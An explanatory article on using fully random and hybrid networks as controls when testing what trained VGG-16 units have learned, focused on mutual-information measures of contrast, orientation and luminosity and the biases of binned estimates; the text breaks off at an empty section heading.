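# Random and partly random networks as controls for what trained convolutional units have learned

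## Why a trained unit needs an untrained comparison

A convolutional neural network is a program that passes an image, represented as a grid of numbers, through a series of layers to produce a score for each category the image might belong to. What each layer computes depends on numbers called weights. These start out random, and training adjusts them until the scores are mostly right. Researchers often find parts of a trained network that respond to a recognisable property of the image, such as its contrast or the direction of an edge, and want to know whether training is responsible. They can't tell from the trained network alone, because a network with the same layers and random weights also responds to contrast and edges to some degree. So they repeat the measurements on a comparison network in which some or all of the weights are random.

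### Convolutional networks and VGG-16

The running example here is VGG-16, a network from the University of Oxford described in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014). It is old and simple by current standards, and people still use it for this kind of work in good part because it is simple. It has 16 layers with weights, 13 convolutional followed by 3 fully connected.

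A convolutional layer consists of filters, small blocks of weights that the network applies at every position of the layer's input. In the first layer of VGG-16, each filter is 3 pixels wide and 3 pixels high and has a weight for each pixel's red, green and blue values, 27 weights in total. At each position, the network multiplies each of the 27 image values under the filter by its weight, sums the products and adds a number called the bias. CS231n's *Convolutional Neural Networks*, the notes for a Stanford course, justifies using the same weights everywhere on the grounds that a feature worth computing in one place is probably worth computing in another.

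The outputs of one filter over all positions form a channel. A unit is one channel at one position, and its output is its activation. VGG-16 takes images of 224 × 224 pixels and has 64 filters in its first layer, so that layer has about 3.2 million units but only 1,792 adjustable parameters. Each filter in the second layer has 576 weights and spans all 64 channels of the first, so each unit there combines the activations of every first-layer channel within a 3 × 3 area.

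After each convolutional layer, the network applies the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which sets negative activations to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. At five points it also applies max-pooling, which keeps only the largest activation in each 2 × 2 block of a channel and so halves the width and height of the grid. In the fully connected layers at the end, each unit has a weight for every activation in the previous layer, and the last layer has 1,000 units, one per category. The ReLU and max-pooling have no weights, so they work the same way after a researcher randomises the network.

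A unit's receptive field is the patch of the input image that can affect it. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, give a formula for its width after $L$ layers:

$$r = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i$$

Here $k_l$ is the width of the window in layer $l$, and $s_i$ is the stride of layer $i$, the number of positions its window moves at each step. Pooling counts as a layer. In VGG-16, the filters have width 3 and stride 1, and the pooling windows have width 2 and stride 2. A unit in the first layer covers 3 pixels across, and a unit in the second covers 5. Each convolution adds 4 pixels instead of 2 after the first pooling layer, 8 after the second, and so on.

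| Layers | Channels (or units) | Positions per channel | Receptive field at the last of these layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional 1–2 | 64 | 224 × 224 | 5 × 5 pixels |
| Convolutional 3–4 | 128 | 112 × 112 | 14 × 14 |
| Convolutional 5–7 | 256 | 56 × 56 | 40 × 40 |
| Convolutional 8–10 | 512 | 28 × 28 | 92 × 92 |
| Convolutional 11–13 | 512 | 14 × 14 | 196 × 196 |
| Fully connected 1–3 | 4,096, then 4,096, then 1,000 | – | whole image |

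A pooling step follows each of the five convolutional groups, and the last pooling step brings the receptive field to 212 pixels. The network has about 138 million weights and biases, most of them in the first fully connected layer.

Training usually starts from random weights. Simonyan and Zisserman drew theirs from a normal distribution centred on zero and set the biases to zero. For their deeper networks, they copied some layers' starting weights from a shallower trained network, since a bad start can stall learning. They then trained the network on photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1.3 million training images in 1,000 categories. After each batch of 256 images, an algorithm called gradient descent shifted every weight slightly in the direction that reduced the error in the category scores. They ran 370,000 of these steps. They did not explicitly train the network to detect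 contrast or edges. If its units carry information about them after training, it is either because that information helps with classification or because the architecture would have produced it anyway.

### Information that rises and then falls

*Prune and distill* (Muratore, Tafazoli and colleagues, 2022) measured how much single units in VGG-16 reveal about simple features of the image patch in their receptive field. Its measure, feature information, is roughly the share of uncertainty about a feature that is removed by knowing a unit's activation, averaged over the units in a layer. In the trained network, information about contrast rose to a peak in the third convolutional layer and then dropped steeply. Information about the orientation of the main edge followed the same course but peaked in the fifth, while information about brightness fell throughout.

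Although a whole layer cannot contain more information about the image than the layer before it, which is its only source, a single unit can contain more than earlier units did because it can combine information that was spread across many of them. This explains the rise, since early layers build contrast detectors and later layers combine these into edge detectors, but the fall is harder to explain. Muratore and colleagues were interested in the fall because single neurons along the rat's visual pathway also convey progressively less about brightness and contrast, and they wanted to know whether the network was actively discarding the same information.

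Training is one possible reason that a network's late units ignore lighting, since ignoring it may help the network recognise a dog in both sun and shade. There is good evidence that training can remove a related kind of information. *How deep convolutional neural networks lose spatial information with training* (Tomasini, Petrini and colleagues, 2022) compares how much a layer's activations change when the image is slightly deformed with how much they change under random noise of the same size. This relative sensitivity to deformation falls from layer to layer after training but not before. Part of the reason is that training can smooth the filters, as it did in layers 2 to 6 of an 11-layer relative of VGG-16 trained on small images. A filter whose nine weights are nearly equal averages its patch and loses the exact position of whatever is there, so these layers had partly become pooling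 layers. This result concerns how whole layers respond to deformation, though, and does not automatically carry over to how single units respond to contrast.

The architecture, rather than training, could well explain why a late unit carries little information about any one simple property. Receptive fields grow, pooling discards three activations in four, and each layer mixes the channels of the one before. Whatever its weights, a late unit's activation is a single number summarising 196 × 196 pixels after a dozen rounds of mixing. But it is not clear from first principles how strong this effect should be. *A Powerful Generative Model Using Random Weights for the Deep Image Representation* (He, Wang and Hopcroft, 2016) reconstructed photographs from the activations of every convolutional layer in a random 19-layer VGG, and the reconstructions were better than those from a trained one. It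 used average pooling in place of max-pooling. Random weights therefore need not destroy the information about the image in a layer as a whole, but they might still spread it so thinly that no single unit reveals much.

Receptive fields also depend more on training than the table above suggests. The formula gives a unit's theoretical field, the region that *can* affect it. Pixels near the middle of that region count for far more than those at its edge, because they reach the unit by more paths. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2017) showed that in a plain stack of $n$ convolutional layers, the effective field, the region with real influence, widens in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$, while the theoretical field widens in proportion to $n$. In the paper's network for labeling street scenes, the top units had a theoretical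 field 505 pixels wide, but their effective field was about 100 pixels across with random weights and about 150 after training.

The measure itself may also change with depth. Contrast in the first layer means the contrast of a patch 3 pixels wide, and in the thirteenth it means the average over most of a photograph. The two have different spreads, because a tiny patch may be anything from black to white, whereas the average brightness of a large one tends to be moderate. The problem is worse for orientation, because a whole scene may have several main orientations or none. Small patches have no meaningful orientation either, which is why Muratore and colleagues left the first two layers out of that analysis. A falling curve could therefore reflect, at least in part, a feature that gets harder to read from any unit as the patch grows.

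### What the controls hold fixed

A control is a comparison case that differs from the case of interest in one known respect. A trained VGG-16 and a random one have the same layers, pooling and theoretical receptive fields, and differ only in their weights. If a researcher gives both networks the same photographs and applies the same measure, any difference between the results must come from the weights. Training is not needed to explain what the results have in common. However, the researcher cannot tell whether the similarity comes from the architecture or the measure, because the two networks share both.

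A property that also appears in a network with random weights is not evidence of learning. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) applied this idea to heat maps meant to show which pixels drove a network's decision. What a network has learned is in its weights, so a map that explains the network ought to change when those weights are randomised. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found that a popular tool for extracting readable features from language models often scored about as well on randomised models as on trained ones. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects many such cases. Its title refers to a brain-imaging study in which standard statistical methods produced apparent responses to human emotions in a dead fish.

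Training can change a network even when a test gives the trained and untrained versions similar scores. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) tested whether one could read chemical properties from the activations of a network that designs molecules. An untrained copy did almost as well on every property, scoring 0.581 for drug-likeness against the trained network's 0.586. Yet only the trained network could design good molecules, so training had changed something that the test did not detect.

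Sometimes an untrained comparison shows that one part of a finding depends on training and another may not. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) examined dimensions of image representation that recur across many different networks. Among trained networks, the more widely shared a dimension was, the better it predicted activity in a high-level visual area of the macaque brain (a correlation of 0.74). Among untrained versions of the same 79 architectures, that correlation was only 0.06, but widely shared dimensions still predicted human judgments of which object in a set is the odd one out (0.67). The link to human judgments may therefore owe a good deal to the architecture and the images, though without the untrained networks it would have looked like a product of learning.

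A **fully random network** has the trained network's architecture, but all its weights are left at random starting values. It is easy to make. In PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.vgg*, from the library that Muratore and colleagues used, one setting determines whether the program loads trained weights or draws new ones from normal distributions centred on zero. Researchers can use a fully random network to find out how much of the trained network's curve, both the rise and the fall, would appear without training. It is less useful for explaining the fall alone. If the random network's early layers never concentrate contrast information in single units, its late layers have little to lose, and a flat curve there does not show what they would do with input rich in that information.

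A hybrid network gives random layers a rich input from trained ones. It keeps the trained weights up to a chosen layer, called the checkpoint layer and written $\ell^*$, and has random weights in every later layer, with no further training. For example, a hybrid VGG-16 with $\ell^* = 5$ has the same activations as the trained network through the fifth convolutional layer, where orientation information peaks. The researcher can then measure whether that information declines in the random layers. If it falls as far as in the fully trained network, the trained weights of the later layers are not needed to explain the decay. If it stays higher, the decay in the trained network depends on training and is called information pruning. In VGG-16, training mattered more for the decay of contrast information than for that of orientation information.

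In most writing on machine learning, a checkpoint is a copy of all the weights saved after a certain number of training steps. Heap and colleagues, for example, included a "Step-0" version of their language models, saved before any training. The checkpoint layer of a hybrid, however, is a place in the network. A copy of VGG-16 saved halfway through training has 16 partly trained layers, whereas a hybrid with $\ell^* = 5$ has 5 fully trained layers and 11 random ones. Researchers can use saved copies to study when a property appears during training, and hybrids to study which layers need their trained weights for it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists partly trained checkpoints and the re-initialisation of single blocks of layers as separate comparisons, each suited to a different question.

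## How the information in a unit is measured

Muratore and colleagues summarised each layer of VGG-16 with one number per image feature, the feature information $U$, and used the same procedure for trained, random and hybrid networks. Several choices in this procedure affect the result, and some may affect trained and random networks differently.

### From activations to a score

They picked 250 units at random from each convolutional layer and from the fully connected layers at the end. All units in a channel share a filter, so 250 units usually cover nearly all 64 filters of the first layer, but only about 200 of the 512 in a late convolutional layer. They then ran 1,500 photographs from ImageNet's validation set, which is not used in training, through the network and recorded each unit's activations before the ReLU. For each photograph, they computed the feature, such as contrast, on the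 patch inside the unit's receptive field. This gave each unit 1,500 pairs of a feature value $X$ and an activation $Y$.

Next they divided the range of each unit's activations into 20 bins of equal width, and did the same for the feature values. Counting the pairs in each cell of the resulting 20 × 20 table and dividing by 1,500 gives the joint probabilities $p(x,y)$. The row and column totals give $p(x)$ and $p(y)$. The mutual information between feature and activation is

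$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log_2\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

This is zero if the two have no statistical relation, and it can't exceed the entropy of the feature, which is the uncertainty about the feature before one looks at the activation:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

Both are in bits. Twenty equally likely bins have an entropy of $\log_2 20 \approx 4.32$ bits, the most that 20 bins allow. Feature information is the ratio of the two quantities, averaged over the $n$ sampled units of layer $\ell$:

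$$U^{\ell} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{I(X_i;Y_i)}{H(X_i)}$$

As a simpler case with two bins, suppose half of the patches have high contrast and half have low contrast, so the entropy is 1 bit. A unit that is strongly active for 90% of the high-contrast patches and 10% of the low-contrast ones carries 0.53 bits of information about contrast, and its score is 0.53. A score of 1 would mean that the activation is always enough to determine the contrast bin.

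Unlike a correlation coefficient, mutual information also registers nonlinear relations, as when a unit is active only at medium contrast. Muratore and colleagues adapted the approach from a study of rat visual cortex, Tafazoli and colleagues (2017), *Emergence of transformation-tolerant representations of visual objects in rat lateral extrastriate cortex*. That study used mutual information partly because it sets an upper limit on how well any method could reconstruct the feature from the response. A rat neuron responds a little differently each time the same picture appears, whereas VGG-16 always produces the same activation for the same photograph. The uncertainty in VGG-16 comes from the variety of the photographs, since two patches with equal contrast can differ in every other way.

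Measurements taken before the ReLU include differences among negative activations, which never reach the next layer. Muratore and colleagues found largely the same trends when they measured after the ReLU, so including these differences seems to matter little overall.

### The four features

| Feature | Definition | Units per layer | Images per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luminosity | Average pixel intensity of the patch | 250 | 1,500 |
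| Contrast | Average output of a Sobel filter over the patch | 250 | 1,500 |
| Orientation | Direction with the most power in the patch's Fourier spectrum | 200 | 500 |
| Corner | The two most prominent directions in that spectrum | 200 | 400 |

A Sobel filter is a standard 3 × 3 filter that estimates how quickly brightness changes from one pixel to the next. The average is presumably taken over the absolute values of these changes, because changes from dark to light and from light to dark would otherwise mostly cancel out.

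To measure orientation, Muratore and colleagues used Fourier analysis, which breaks a patch down into striped patterns of different widths and directions. The direction with the most power is the dominant orientation. The analysis also gives a strength index between 0 and 1, which is high when the patch has at least one very sharp edge. Because many patches have no clear edge, the researchers kept only the 200 of a layer's 250 units with the highest average index over all 1,500 images. For each of those units, they then used only the 500 images with the highest index. For corners, they selected 200 units and 400 images using a second index, which is high when at least two directions have similar power.

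The filtering depends on the photographs and the receptive fields but not on the weights, so it is the same for trained and random networks. However, it makes the points along an orientation curve come from different sets of photographs. The images chosen for an early layer have a sharp edge in one small spot, while those chosen for a late layer have a strong direction across most of the scene.

The meaning of contrast also changes with depth, partly because large patches vary less in their averages and partly because an edge takes up a smaller share of a wider patch. If the left half of a patch is black and the right half is white, brightness changes only along the boundary, so the Sobel average for a patch 196 pixels wide is about a fourteenth of that for one 14 pixels wide. On a large patch, the Sobel average therefore mostly measures the amount of fine detail. Tafazoli and colleagues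 instead used the standard deviation of brightness, which would be the same for both patches.

They also weighted each picture by a map of how strongly the neuron responded at each position. The VGG-16 study weights every pixel of the theoretical receptive field equally, although a unit's effective field can be much smaller. A late unit might track the contrast in the middle of its field quite well and still get a low score, because the feature is an average over the whole field. If training widens the effective field in VGG-16, as it did in Luo and colleagues' network, the mismatch between the theoretical and effective fields is worse for the random network. That would make the random network's late scores too low relative to the trained network's, so the mismatch could not explain a case where the trained network scores lower.

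### Bias from a limited number of images

A unit can appear informative by chance. If 1,500 images are divided into 20 contrast bins, each bin holds about 75 images, and a unit's activations will differ slightly from bin to bin even if they are unrelated to contrast. These accidental differences increase the calculated mutual information, so raw estimates are too high on average.

Panzeri and Treves (1996), in *Analytical estimates of limited sampling biases in different information measures*, worked out the largest part of this error so that researchers could estimate it from the data and subtract it. In the form that Tafazoli and colleagues give, with the symbols changed to match those above, it is

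$$\text{bias} \approx \frac{1}{2N\ln 2}\left[\sum_{x}(R_x-1)-(R-1)\right]$$

Here $N$ is the number of images, $R$ is the number of activation bins the unit uses across all images, and $R_x$ is the number it uses for images in feature bin $x$. If the unit uses all 20 activation bins in every case, the bracket is $20 \times 19 - 19 = 19 \times 19 = 361$. The bias is then $361/(2 \times 1{,}500 \times \ln 2) \approx 0.17$ bits for 1,500 images and about 0.52 bits for the 500 images of the orientation analysis. These are 4% and 12% of the maximum entropy of 4.32 bits, so without a correction, a unit unrelated to orientation could have a score of about 0.12.

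Muratore and colleagues applied the Panzeri–Treves correction, but it is approximate. It removes only the leading term of the bias, and it relies on an estimate of $R_x$, because a small sample will miss some of the rarer activation bins. Tafazoli and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the correction is reliable with at least four trials per stimulus for each response bin. They had about nine, because they showed each picture some 26 times and used only three response bins. The VGG-16 analysis had 3.75 images per cell for luminosity and contrast, which is close to four, and 1.25 for orientation, which is well short. These figures make the VGG-16 samples look slightly worse than they are, because a unit that tracks the feature leaves many cells empty and so needs fewer images.

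Information about corners is even harder to measure because the feature is a pair of angles. With 20 bins for each angle, there are 400 pairs, as many as there are images. Most pairs would contain one image or none, and a single image gives almost no information about the spread of activations for its pair.

Other corrections work better for small samples. In *Correcting for the sampling bias problem in spike train information measures*, Panzeri, Senatore and colleagues (2007) recommend combining a method like this one with a procedure that shuffles the data. They found the combination unbiased with as few trials per stimulus as there are possible responses. The orientation analysis, with 25 images per feature bin and 20 activation bins, would fall just inside that range. Muratore and colleagues cite this work but mention only the Panzeri–Treves method.

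The results hardly changed over five repetitions with new units, images and random weights, so the choice of 250 units added little noise. The repetitions can't rule out bias, because each used the same number of images and so had roughly the same bias. Comparing with a random network doesn't necessarily remove the bias either, because a unit whose activations fall in a few bins has a smaller bias than one that uses all 20, and training may change which kind is more common. For luminosity and contrast, the bias is only about 0.04 on the scale of $U$ before any correction, so what remains afterwards is probably minor, but small differences in orientation or corner information are less reliable.

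### What the bins do

Equal-width bins cause a separate problem when a unit has a few activations much larger than the rest. The largest one sets the range, and most of the others land in the same bin. This matters because mutual information can't exceed the entropy of the activation, just as it can't exceed that of the feature. If 95% of a unit's activations fall in one bin and the rest spread evenly over the other 19, the entropy of the activation is

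$$0.95\log_2\frac{1}{0.95} + 0.05\log_2\frac{19}{0.05} \approx 0.50 \text{ bits}$$

If the feature values spread evenly over their own bins, $U$ for this unit can't exceed $0.50/4.32 \approx 0.12$, no matter how closely the activation follows the feature. For 1,500 activations that follow a bell curve, the entropy is about 3.6 bits and the maximum $U$ is about 0.84. These calculations are illustrative and don't come from Muratore and colleagues.

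Training could plausibly push units towards the low ceiling. A late unit in a trained network might respond strongly to a few kinds of object and weakly to everything else. If random units have less extreme activations, the trained network would get a lower $U$ even if both kinds of unit ranked the patches by contrast equally well. One could then mistake a change in the distribution of activations for a loss of information about contrast.

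One check is to use bins that each contain the same number of activations, which gives every unit the same activation entropy. Tafazoli and colleagues did this for the rat neurons. They also found similar patterns across the visual areas with other numbers of bins. Such checks are common in neuroscience. For example, *Confirmation bias through selective readout of information encoded in human parietal cortex* reports results for three bins and confirms the same qualitative patterns with five, seven and nine. The main text of the VGG-16 study reports similar trends in other VGG networks, but no test with different bins. The similar trends after the ReLU don't establish whether the choice of bins affects the results, because the ReLU puts all negative activations into the lowest bin, which tends to worsen the crowding.

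Narrower bins alone would not solve the problem, because with narrow enough bins each of the 1,500 photographs would fall in its own activation bin. Each photograph has one contrast value, so the raw score would then be 1 for every unit, trained or random.

Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, studied a version of this problem for the information a whole layer carries about the whole input. Earlier studies had found that binned estimates of this information fell during training, apparently because the network was compressing its input. But in a network without noise and with strictly increasing activation functions, different inputs almost always produce different activations, so the true information does not depend on the weights. It is infinite for continuous inputs and equals the entropy of the inputs when they form a finite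 set. When Goldfeld and colleagues shrank the bins for a small network with 4,096 possible inputs, the estimates converged to that entropy, a constant 12 bits. Estimates with wider bins had fallen because training clustered the activations for inputs of the same class until many of them shared a bin.

Other papers have reached similar conclusions. *Information Bottleneck* (2021) points out that the number of bins limits the entropy one can measure, so changing the number changes the results. The review *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020) gives the example that when bins are wider than the gaps between clusters, most points fall into one bin and the estimate is close to zero. According to *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020), binned estimates reveal more about the estimator and the dataset than about the true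 information, though they do reflect how a layer arranges its inputs. *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* (2023) is more favourable and offers a theoretical justification for binning in the context of limits on how badly a network can do on new data, which would be useless if they relied on infinite information.

Only part of this criticism applies to $U$. Feature information concerns one property of a patch, not the whole image, and patches with the same contrast can give a unit quite different activations. The true information is therefore finite in general and depends on the weights. However, $U$ still depends on the bins, so it seems best to think of it as the share of a feature's uncertainty that one could remove by knowing the activation to within a twentieth of its range. *Information Bottleneck* describes how to avoid choosing bins by studying networks with low-precision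 arithmetic. Their units have only a limited number of possible activations, so one can compute the information exactly.

### One unit and the whole layer

A theorem called the data processing inequality implies that a whole layer can't contain more information about the image than the layer before it, which is its only source. Muratore and colleagues stress that single units can still become more informative with depth. Suppose two neighbouring pixels are each black (0) or white (1) with equal probability, independently of each other. Whether they differ is a crude form of contrast, and neither pixel alone carries any information about it. A unit with weights of 1 and −1 has an activation of 0 if the pixels match and 1 or −1 if they differ, so it carries the full bit of information about whether they differ. The ReLU then turns the −1 into 0, which leaves about 0.31 bits.

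Once Tafazoli and colleagues compared only objects of similar brightness, they found that neurons in the rat's later visual areas carried more information about an object's identity, despite changes in its appearance, than neurons in the first area. The last area they recorded from has about 2% of the surface of the first and presumably far fewer neurons, so more information per neuron doesn't imply more in total. Some connections between the areas also skip stages, so the data processing inequality wouldn't apply in its simple form.

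Conversely, a layer can keep a feature while its units appear to lose it. Suppose each of 512 units has a correlation of 0.1 with contrast. If the quantities follow bell curves, each unit carries less than 0.01 bits of information about contrast. But if the other influences on these units are independent across units, the average of all 512 has a correlation of about 0.9 with contrast. Real units share many influences, so the gain would be smaller, but there is no reason to think it would disappear. $U$ is also an average, so a value of 0.05 could mean that every unit carries a little information about contrast, or that one in ten scores 0.5 and the rest score zero.

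Goldfeld and colleagues found such a difference between single units and whole layers in a small convolutional network trained on handwritten digits. Even when they sorted each activation into just two bins, the pattern across a whole layer differed for nearly every one of 10,000 images, in every layer and throughout training. Yet most single units in the third layer lost entropy as training went on, meaning that their activations became less varied. The experiment tracked changes over training rather than depth, and it measured entropy rather than information about contrast.

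The 20-bin table is impractical for many units, since a table for 100 units would have $20^{100}$ activation patterns. To measure what many units contain together, researchers usually train a decoder, a simple program that predicts the feature from all their activations, and test it on images it has not seen. A linear decoder bases its prediction on a weighted sum of the activations. It can combine weak signals from many units, but it can miss information that only a nonlinear combination would reveal. Tafazoli and colleagues therefore used mutual information to estimate how much a neuron conveys in total, and a linear decoder to measure how much of that is easy to read out.

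Muratore and colleagues used linear decoders for object category but not for contrast or orientation. They trained linear support vector machines to tell apart 10 ImageNet categories, with 250 training images and 50 test images per category. Each decoder took 100 units as input, and they averaged the accuracy over 200 random groups of units from each layer. In the trained network, both decoding accuracy and the information that single units carried about category rose in the later layers. In the random network, decoding was also better than chance, even though single units' information about category did not rise in the later layers.

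Applying a similar decoder for contrast to the late layers of trained, random and hybrid networks would help to show whether information about contrast is lost or spread across many units. The test would need many more units to be conclusive, because the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has about 100,000, and a decoder could fail to recover contrast from a random 100 of them even if the layer as a whole still contained that information.

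## What a fully random network shows

Muratore and colleagues drew new weights for the random VGG-16 in each of their five repetitions and got nearly the same curves, so the curves don't depend on one particular set of random weights. They used the same trained weights every time, so the small spread in the trained curves reflects only the choice of units and photographs. A second training run might have given somewhat different results.

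### The two sets of curves

| Image property | Trained network | Random network |
|---|---|---|
| Luminosity | Far below the random network from the first layer on, and falls with depth | Starts high and falls gradually |
| Contrast | Rises to a peak in convolutional layer 3, then falls steeply | Lower than the trained network in the first layers, higher in the last |
| Orientation | Rises to a peak in convolutional layer 5, then falls steeply | No such peak; higher than the trained network in the last layers |
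| Corners | Rises to a peak in convolutional layer 5, then falls more slowly, with a plateau in the middle layers | No such peak |
| Object category | Low for about half the depth, then rises, abruptly in the fully connected layers | No trend |

Only the trained network had the peaks, so they depend on training. If they came only from the way contrast and orientation change as patches grow, both networks should have had them.

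The late layers are more surprising because trained units there revealed less than random units about both contrast and orientation. If the architecture alone determined how much a late unit can reveal about contrast, the two should be about equal, so something about the trained weights must be responsible. The cause could be a few extreme activations crowding the rest into one bin rather than a loss of information in the ordinary sense.

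Late random units have some information about contrast, even without training, because their activations scale with the network's input. In PyTorch's code, all biases start at zero. A layer without biases only multiplies and adds, so halving all its inputs halves all its outputs, and the ReLU and max-pooling preserve this proportion. If someone fades a photograph by moving every pixel halfway towards the average colour of the training set, which the network treats as zero, every activation in the random network halves, including those in the last layer. Photographs with little contrast therefore tend to produce small activations at any depth, although two different photographs with equal contrast can still produce very different activations. A trained network has nonzero biases, which break the proportion.

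### Object category

Muratore and colleagues used the same measure for object category, replacing contrast or orientation with the photograph's ImageNet label. This curve deserves less trust than the others. If the 1,500 photographs came from all 1,000 categories, each category had only one or two, so the data are about as sparse as those for corners.

The linear decoders, trained on 250 images per category, are better evidence. Their accuracy was close to perfect in the final layers of the trained network. In about the first half of the network, however, they did almost equally well with trained and random units. Training had changed the information about contrast and orientation in single units of these layers, but this did not make the category easier to decode from 100 units.

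Part of this tie may come from the sampling. In the first layer, 100 units with receptive fields of 3 × 3 pixels cover at most 900 of the image's 50,176 pixels, or less than 2%. A decoder could not recognise a dog from so little of the image, whatever the network's weights. By the seventh layer, each unit covers 40 × 40 pixels and 100 of them can cover most of the image, so a tie at that depth is more informative.

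### Why luminosity falls without training

The random network clearly loses sensitivity to only one feature, luminosity. Muratore and colleagues explain the luminosity curves of both the trained and random networks by the average weight of a filter. Training produces filters with spatial structure, such as positive weights on one side and negative on the other. If the weights sum to nearly zero, a uniformly bright patch and a uniformly dark one give almost the same activation, so the activation carries little information about luminosity. According to the paper, random weights in the small filters of the early layers often have the same sign, so their activations follow the brightness of the patch. Larger filters average over more random weights, which brings the average closer to zero, so sensitivity to luminosity should fade.

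The paper's explanation of the trained network holds up well, since its comparison of the average weights of first-layer filters in the two networks supports the idea that training balances them. Its explanation of the random network is weaker. The chance that 27 random weights all have the same sign is only about 1 in 67 million. Their sum matters instead, and it is usually some way from zero, in large filters as well as small ones.

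A short calculation, which does not come from Muratore and colleagues, shows the problem. Suppose a filter has $K$ weights $w_i$, drawn independently with mean zero and variance $s^2$. Let each input be $m + d_i$, where $m$ is the brightness shared by the whole patch and $d_i$ is detail, which is uncorrelated from one input to the next. Both are centred on zero, with variances $\sigma_m^2$ and $\sigma_d^2$. The activation is

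$$a = m\sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i + \sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i d_i$$

The first term is the contribution of brightness and the second is the contribution of detail. Averaged over random filters and patches, their squares are

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(m\sum_i w_i\Big)^2\Big] = K s^2\sigma_m^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_i w_i d_i\Big)^2\Big] = K s^2\sigma_d^2$$

The ratio is $\sigma_m^2/\sigma_d^2$ for any filter size. The average weight shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$, but the unit sums $K$ weights, so the typical sum grows in proportion to $\sqrt{K}$. The contribution of detail grows at the same rate. A balanced filter of the kind training produces is different because its first term is zero for every patch.

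Every filter in VGG-16 is 3 × 3, so its number of weights depends only on the number of input channels. A filter has 27 weights in the first layer, 1,152 in the fourth and 4,608 from the ninth convolutional layer on. The two random layers that the paper compares are the first and the fourth. With PyTorch's starting weights, the typical size of a filter's average weight falls by a factor of about nine between these layers. The typical size of the sum of its weights, which multiplies the brightness, rises by a factor of about 4.6.

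The result also holds when the detail is correlated. He, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Randomness in Deconvolutional Networks for Visual Representation*, proved that for random filters with no preferred direction, the expected squared activation after the ReLU is proportional to the sum of the squared inputs, whether those inputs form a uniform patch, an edge or a speckle.

A shrinking average weight therefore can't explain the random network's decline by itself. A more likely cause is that the patches get larger. Patches 3 pixels wide vary mostly in overall brightness, while wide patches vary less in brightness and contain more detail. If both brightness and detail are normally distributed, a typical random filter carries about 1.7 bits of information about brightness when brightness contributes nine times as much variance as detail, and half a bit when they contribute equally. These figures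 are for a single filter applied to pixels, so they are only a rough guide to deeper units.

The ReLU probably contributes as well. A first-layer channel whose weights have a positive sum is active for uniform patches brighter than average, and one with a negative sum is active for darker ones. A random second-layer unit therefore applies different sets of weights to bright and dark patches. In about half of these units, the two sets push the activation in the same direction, so a bright patch and a dark patch can produce the same activation. Neither this effect nor the growth of the patches requires the average weight to shrink.

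### Invariance in earlier studies

Researchers had used random networks in a similar way before 2022, including to study invariance. A unit is invariant to a property of an image if its activation stays roughly the same when that property changes. Convolution and pooling might seem to produce invariance by design, and an obvious way to test this is to examine an untrained network.

Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018), in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, applied this control to VGG-19, a relative of VGG-16 with three more convolutional layers. For each unit, they generated a batch of images that all activated it strongly but differed from one another as much as possible. They then measured how far apart they could push the images before the average activation fell below 90% of its maximum. In the fifth convolutional layer of the trained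 network, the smallest distance between any two images in a batch could grow by a factor of 2 to 100. All 256 channels in that layer were more invariant than the random units. Trained units were also more invariant in the other six layers tested (the second to fourth and the sixth to eighth).

Some of the trained units responded to a texture, such as a dark grid, wherever its lines fell. Others responded to a shape in a fixed place but tolerated changes in its size or colour. Cadena and colleagues measured the distance between images using the activations of the preceding layer, which is trained in one network and random in the other. They rescaled the distances so that both networks started from 1, but the same change to an image could still give a relatively large distance in one network and a small one in the other. This difference in measurement seems unlikely to explain all of the gap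 between the two networks' results, because the gap is so wide.

What training produces also depends on the architecture. Cadena and colleagues repeated the analysis on ResNet-50, a network whose connections can skip layers, trained on the same photographs. In layers with receptive fields of comparable size, it had far fewer units invariant to a texture's position than VGG-19. The random-weight control showed that VGG-19 needed training to develop this invariance, but showing that training alone was not enough required a second trained architecture.

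Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018), in *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, looked for units that resemble neurons in V4, an area in the middle of the monkey's visual pathway. Many V4 neurons respond to a particular curvature at a particular position on an object's outline, such as a sharp point at the upper left. The researchers showed 362 images of simple shapes to AlexNet, an eight-layer network from 2012, and fitted a model of this response to each unit. They measured the fit as the correlation between the model's predictions and the unit's activations.

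In an untrained AlexNet, only about 14% of units had a correlation above 0.5, and none reached the upper range found in the trained network. When Pospisil and colleagues instead shuffled each trained unit's activations among the 362 images, 99% of units had correlations below 0.07. Shuffling destroys any relation between shape and activation, whereas random filters still respond to shapes in an orderly way. A researcher who used only the shuffled control would therefore overestimate the effect of training.

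The difference was larger for invariance to position. Pospisil and colleagues measured whether a unit kept its preferences among the shapes when they moved the shapes sideways. In the trained network, units in deeper layers were much more likely to do so. Hardly any units in the untrained network's fully connected layers were more invariant than the median unit in those layers of the trained network, even though both networks had the same pooling.

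The 14% figure may depend on the starting values. The untrained AlexNet had small random weights, mostly with a standard deviation of 0.01, and biases of 1 in five of its eight layers. A positive bias keeps more units above zero, where the ReLU leaves activations unchanged, so the network behaves more like a linear one. The random VGG-16 had zero biases, so the two untrained networks may process images quite differently.

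### Recovering images from random layers

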